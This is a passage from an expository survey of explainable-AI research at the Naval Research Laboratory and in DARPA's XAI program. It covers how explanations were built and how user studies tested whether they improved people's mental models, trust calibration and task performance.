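NCARAI built and tested explanations for a robot that changes how it carries out a task. An earlier paper, *Trust-Guided Behavior Adaptation Using Case-Based Reasoning* (Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, 2015), presents an agent that adjusts its behavior to keep its operator's trust. The agent estimates how much the operator trusts it, changes its behavior if the estimate is too low, and stores what happened as a case so that it can adapt faster next time. These changes may puzzle the operator, even though the robot makes them for the operator's benefit.

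Floyd and Aha (2017) therefore had the robot explain why it had adapted. It drew its explanations from the stored cases, so the designers did not have to collect more knowledge. In a simulated robotics domain, the explanations closely matched the operator's assessment of the robot's behavior.

This result is more concrete than anything in the rebel-agent paper, but it is limited. The operators seem to have been simulated as well. In the conference version of the work, the robot had 25 cases from two kinds of operator, one concerned with speed and the other with detection. The match with the operator's assessment shows that the robot had identified what the operator objected to, but not that a person would learn anything from the explanation. An operator who has just complained that the robot is slow already knows why it sped up. The explanation would be more useful to a teammate who hadn't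 heard the complaint, or to the same operator a week later.

In *Why Explain?*, a talk for the 2017 workshop, Raymond Sheh of Curtin University discussed who wants explanations and why, and proposed classifying XAI methods by those reasons. Sheh later co-wrote, with Mark Roberts of NRL, Aha and six others, *What was I planning to do?*, another paper on the program of the 2018 workshop in Delft.

### When there is no plan to read

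Most of these explanations depend on symbols that a programmer chose, such as a named goal, a required condition or an expected effect. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning may have none of these, only a policy that maps situations to actions. One could object that NCARAI's approach works only for the kind of agent that was already easiest to explain. Langley and colleagues acknowledged that statistical learning had made explanation harder. The problem also affects some of the center's own agents. In one project that Aha describes, an agent learned by reinforcement which goals to choose for its units in a strategy game.

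*Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* takes methods that give concise reasons for a single decision by a learned policy and extends them to a series of decisions. Under certain assumptions, the number of single-decision problems to solve grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence, which makes long sequences more manageable. But an operator could know which facts led to each action and still not know what the agent was trying to achieve.

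An agent can learn its goals in a form people can read. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (Brameld, Castro and colleagues, including Roberts and Aha, 2024) did this with ActorSim, NRL's goal reasoning software, whose rules had all been written by hand. When a human trainer disagrees with one of the system's decisions, the trainer takes over and demonstrates the right one. The system then builds a new rule for similar cases. The paper demonstrates the method in a simulation of a city-wide disaster.

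Readable rules seem more promising for choosing goals than for most things a network learns. A rescue vehicle may have millions of possible camera images but only a few goals, all of which a person can name. Designers could leave steering and perception to neural networks and keep the choice of goals in readable rules. But the rules would still depend on the networks' output. If a network misclassifies a shadow as a fire, the agent will make a bad decision and explain it clearly and faithfully.

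### Recent work on changed goals

Researchers outside NRL have continued to work on the question of why an agent did one thing and not another. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extended a method for agents that reason with beliefs, desires and intentions so that the agents can answer such questions. The answers were significantly shorter than answers to a plain "why", as Miller and his colleagues would have predicted in 2017.

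*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a rover that sets out for one waypoint, detects an apparent obstacle, and goes to a different waypoint. If asked why, it could reply that its sensors show an obstacle and that it is not supposed to hit obstacles. It could also show the operator a picture of the obstacle. The picture is useful because the agent's explanation of a surprise is a hypothesis, and the operator may be able to see that it is wrong.

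Both examples involve a fairly simple choice. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, a summary of doctoral research in Barcelona, Montese notes that existing approaches often assume an agent has a single goal or several independent ones. An agent that suspends one goal to pursue another does not fit that assumption.

*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026), a recent NCARAI paper, describes an agent that changes its goals. The agent is a simulated rescue boat that picks up tsunami survivors around nine islands and can carry two at a time. Waves may knock survivors overboard, which the boat discovers only when it delivers fewer people to its base than it expected. It then suspends its survey of the remaining coast and goes back to search the area it surveyed last. The simulations were run in batches of 100. With unlimited time and waves covering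 at least a tenth of the map, this boat saved many more people than one that never went back. With a strict time limit, the two did about equally well except in the roughest conditions, where going back helped slightly.

The researchers were studying how to choose goals and did not have the boat explain itself, but it records much of what an explanation would require. Each goal has a place to store what went wrong, such as a violated requirement, a missing effect or a missed deadline, and the agent uses this information to decide what to do next. The planner derives each new goal from the overall rescue mission, which provides a reason for the goal. An operator who saw the boat return to an island it had already surveyed could learn from these records that someone was missing. The operator might then ask whether the search was worth the delay for people still waiting on the other islands.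 The operator could not learn that from the boat's records, because the boat always pursues the most recent goal on its list.

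## How NRL judged whether explanations helped

It takes an experiment with people to find out whether records like the rescue boat's would help an operator do anything better. NRL took on such questions for the whole DARPA program. Aha led the evaluation at first, and Eric Vorm had taken over by the final year.

### Five measures of an explanation

Gunning and Aha divide the effectiveness of an explanation into five measures:

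| Measure | What the evaluator looks at |
|---|---|
| Goodness | Whether the explanation meets criteria for a good explanation that researchers set beforehand |
| Satisfaction | How complete, useful, accurate and satisfying users say it is |
| Mental model | How well users understand the system and predict what it will do in new situations |
| Task performance | How well users do the job that the system is meant to support |
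| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether users know when to trust the system's recommendations and when not to |

An expert can judge an explanation's goodness with a checklist and no users, and a questionnaire is enough to measure user satisfaction. The other three measures require testing users on something they can get wrong.

Gunning and Aha wanted the teams to measure the accuracy of the underlying model separately from the items on the list, to see whether making a system explainable had made it better or worse at its task than the best non-explainable systems. Explanations can be useless even when the model is very accurate, and a good explanation of a poor model may help by showing the user how poor it is.

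The measures can also move in opposite directions. With invented numbers, suppose an analyst reviews 100 video clips that a system has flagged. The system is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20. The analyst reviews one such batch without explanations and a similar batch with them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the system (1 to 7) | 4 | 6 |
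| Correct flags accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong flags rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 3 |
| Appropriate decisions, out of 100 | 82 | 79 |

With explanations, the analyst likes the system more and agrees with it 93 times instead of 78. But the explanations sound convincing even when the system is wrong, so the analyst now catches only 3 of the 20 false alarms. The system is 80 percent accurate in both cases, so accepting every flag would produce 80 appropriate decisions. The analyst makes more than 80 without explanations and fewer than 80 with them. A study that measured only satisfaction or agreement would count these explanations as a success.

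### From explanation to performance

NRL's evaluation followed a model by IHMC, the Florida institute that advised the program on psychology. In this model, a user may begin by trusting or mistrusting the system for no good reason. An explanation revises the user's mental model of the system, which should improve the user's performance on the task and bring their trust in line with how reliable the system is. Researchers can test each step, so they can see where an explanation failed. For example, users may have liked the explanation but learned nothing from it, or learned something that did not help with the task.

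DARPA had also asked IHMC for a computational version of this model, to be checked against the developer teams' results. Gunning and colleagues called this "a bridge too far", and IHMC produced descriptive models instead. The teams could use these to decide what to measure, but not to predict how much a given explanation would help.

The planned experiments had four conditions. In one, people used the explainable system with its explanations switched off. In another, the system explained every decision. In a third, it gave partial explanations, with some features removed. The control group used a state-of-the-art system that could not explain its decisions.

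Comparing full explanations with none isolates the effect of the explanations, because the same model makes the decisions in both conditions. Partial explanations help show which features matter. The control group matters because people might do better with a system's explanations than without them, but still do worse than they would with a more accurate ordinary system.

### Grading studies instead of ranking systems

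In the first of three rounds of evaluation, in the fall of 2018, each team chose its own test problem. For the other two, DARPA originally planned to let the teams choose between two common problems defined by NRL. Teams working on the same problem could then have been compared directly.

The program dropped this plan. Gunning and colleagues write that it quickly became clear that exploring a variety of approaches across many problem domains would be more valuable. The decision had some merit, because the teams were explaining medical images, driving and strategy games to different kinds of user, and a common problem would have favored whichever method happened to suit it. But the program also gave up the most direct way to find out which methods worked best.

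Aha wrote the report on the first round, dated May 2019, with two researchers from Knexus, the company that had worked with NCARAI on its agents. Vorm, who led the evaluation in the final year, was deputy director of another NRL unit, the Laboratory for Autonomous Systems Research. His team developed the Explanation Scoring System, which scored how appropriate and robust each user study's design was. It covered the task, the domain, the explanations, the interface, the users, the hypothesis, the data collection and the analysis. In the invented example above, an assessor might ask whether the participants resembled real analysts, and whether 20 false alarms were enough to reveal misplaced trust.

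A high score therefore meant that a study tested an explanation fairly, even if it found the explanation useless. The scores could not be used to rank the eleven teams' systems or to choose among DARPA's three technical strategies. Gunning and Aha had expected the evaluations to show what specific techniques contributed to the trade-off between performance and explainability. Matt Turek took over the program from Gunning in 2019. When he presented its results near the end of the program, his graph of that trade-off was still labeled "notional".

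### What the program reported

About 12,700 people took part in the teams' user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through it unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. These totals combine many studies with different tasks and measures, so they are a poor guide to how strong the evidence is for any one explanation.

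Insiders wrote the program's retrospective. Gunning and Turek had managed the program, Vorm had led its evaluation, and Yunyan Wang advised DARPA as a contractor. They conclude that the program "demonstrated definitively" the importance of careful user studies. This claim about method is easier to support than a claim that explanations generally work, for which they give no overall figure.

Turek's slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, list more specific findings. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that only gave decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to be useful. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. The mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. The measures could also change over time, which is a problem for any study that tests people in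 a single session.

The finding about wrong answers is encouraging because it is the reverse of the invented example. It also helps researchers design tests, because a study may miss the benefit of a good explanation if the AI is nearly always right or the task is easy.

Turek also reports that letting users advise a system raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone. UC Berkeley's researchers had advised a self-driving car with written rules, which could supply knowledge about the world that the learning algorithm had missed. The advice also made the car safer, so users had some reason to trust it more, although greater trust is not necessarily appropriate.

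In a Rutgers study, radiologists saw examples chosen to explain how an algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung. They could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition. By the five measures, they had a fairly good mental model of the system, which is separate from skill at the medical task.

The retrospective also reports evidence against the assumption that accuracy and explainability conflict. Training a system to produce explanations gives it extra feedback, which can lead it to learn better representations. Gunning and colleagues add that this may not always hold, and that much work remains to find out when it does.

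Turek's figures come from a related technique, Berkeley's Guided Zoom, which compares the evidence behind a classifier's decision with the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and can correct the initial answer. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on pictures of birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs, and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. These gains show that tools developed for explanation can improve a model, whether or not anyone reads the explanations. They don't show that training a model to explain itself makes it more accurate, because Guided Zoom corrects answers when the classifier makes a decision, not during training.

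### A teammate that fails a third of the time

Charles River Analytics tested its explanations on people playing StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a small custom version in which two groups of five marines defend a base against attackers that arrive three at a time. The player can command both groups or hand one over to an AI agent. Each wave is worth up to 300 points, with 20 for each surviving marine and up to 100 for the condition of the supply depot.

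The researchers designed the agent to fail in about a third of the waves. One version stopped attacking and walked toward the enemy if there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Players therefore had a strong reason to learn when to hand a group over to the agent.

The participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II. The researchers measured their performance and mental models when they played alone, with the agent before any explanation, and with the agent after the explanations. The explanations accompanied a replay of the game and showed players what had led to each action and what would have changed it. In an example from XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a page in the program's public toolkit, the agent would have moved elsewhere if more than two enemies had been in the top half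 of the screen.

These statements came from a separate causal model of the agent, fitted to several hundred episodes of play. The model was over 99 percent accurate on data the team held back for testing.

After the explanations, participants understood the agent better, made better choices about when to use it, and scored higher. Some worked around its weaknesses by positioning their own marines to draw enemies out of the quadrant where it would fail. They also rated the explanations highly, according to *CAMEL*, Charles River Analytics' page on the project. In the company's earlier experiment on detecting pedestrians, by contrast, explanations raised the trust of 22 participants but did not help them predict the system's answers.

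By the last stage the players had also had more practice, but Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations, which makes practice a less likely cause. The effect of the explanations is harder to separate from the effect of the teaching that came with them. Experimenters led a tutorial, had participants read explanations aloud and reflect on them, and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad play. The researchers left the full findings, including the number of participants, to another publication, so their account is better evidence of an effect than of its size.

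Players needed this much teaching partly because they arrived with firm ideas about game AI. Some dismissed the agent after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because a human would never fail in that way.

The team had also studied an earlier agent that played the Atari game Amidar well and seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment, but the explanations of its moves made no sense. When the researchers removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, its score fell sharply. The agent had memorized good moves for familiar situations and had no strategy to explain, so no interface could fix the problem. A plausible story about dodging enemies would have given users a false mental model.

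### No best explanation at Oregon State

The Charles River study compared one kind of explanation with none. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State, summarizes an experiment that compared several kinds. The 124 participants watched an agent choose which quarter of a map to attack. One group got no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight what the agent was paying attention to. A third saw bars showing the types of reward the agent expected from each choice, and a fourth saw both.

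Each session lasted two hours and covered 14 decisions. Participants predicted each decision before seeing it and, at the end, described how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions to measure their mental models.

Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none. The reward bars helped people predict the next decision more than the saliency maps did, but results in every group varied widely from one decision to another, and no group showed signs of improving over time. In the original paper, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues add that the combined explanation required disproportionate mental effort. In some situations, people who saw both explanations predicted worse than everyone else, including those who saw none.

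Asking people to describe an agent and asking them to predict its next move both test their mental model of it, but here different explanations did better on each test. A team that ran only one test could have reported a single winner.

The Oregon State researchers then gave people a procedure for using explanations, adapted from the Army's after-action review, in which soldiers go over what should have happened, what did happen and why. Participants predicted what the agent would do, watched it, studied the explanation and wrote down what they had learned. In a later experiment, everyone had the same explanations of an agent with ten known reasoning flaws, but only some followed the procedure. Those who did filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, against 6.3 for the others. They also found a larger share of the real flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

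This fits the StarCraft result. In both cases the people who benefited had worked through the explanations step by step, which an analyst with a queue of clips may not have time to do.

### Testing against empty explanations

A study that compares an explanation only with no explanation can't separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of being given any reason. Researchers at the University of Tulsa therefore added a group that received what they call "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but contain no new information.

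In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical retirees to claim Social Security, the US public pension. The participants, in three groups of 63, saw the right answer after each of ten practice cases. One group saw only the answer. Another also got an empty explanation, for instance that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The third also got an informative explanation, for instance that this person will live a long time and so should file later to increase their monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

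In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used the same three groups to teach two chess tactics on Mechanical Turk. They analyzed test results from 70 people, scoring them on how quickly and in how few moves they solved puzzles.

| Explanation | Social Security test: average error in years (lower is better) | Chess test: average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
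| None | 2.87 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 3.05 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 2.52 | 0.129 |

Informative explanations worked significantly better than empty ones in both studies. They were not significantly better than no explanation on either measure in the table, although in the Social Security study the informative group earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. The chess result is weaker because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes.

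Satisfaction ratings did not reflect the difference in quality. People in the Social Security study were equally satisfied with the informative agent and the empty one, within the researchers' preset margin of half a point on a seven-point scale. In the chess study, satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three groups.

Shymanski and colleagues had also expected people to be more satisfied with any explanation, however poor, than with none. The abstract of the chess paper presents this as demonstrated, but neither study's results support it. The studies do indicate that satisfaction can't be used to distinguish a good explanation from an empty one, so it is a poor measure on its own.

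The studies have only limited relevance to DARPA's question. They tested whether explanations teach people a task, not whether explanations help people rely on an agent appropriately. The agent's answers were always right, so participants never had to decide whether to trust it. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand.

### How often researchers test on people

DARPA required its teams to run user studies, which seem to be rare elsewhere. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on XAI. Only 253 had phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers, most of them in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's AI groups, read these papers and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 reported a test on people, which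 is 0.7 percent of the 18,254. Suh had expected 30 or 40 percent, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

The true figure is probably much higher. The search left out workshop papers and could miss any study that the abstract did not mention. The published list of search terms also pairs "user" with words such as "test", "trial" and "interview" but not with "study", so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract said only "user study". Suh and colleagues respond that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7 percent. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which only one in five had evaluated a method with users. That may be a better estimate for prominent work.

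Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues did find were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Some had only two or three experts, and many relied on students, even for systems meant for doctors or pilots. Many evaluations only asked people whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.
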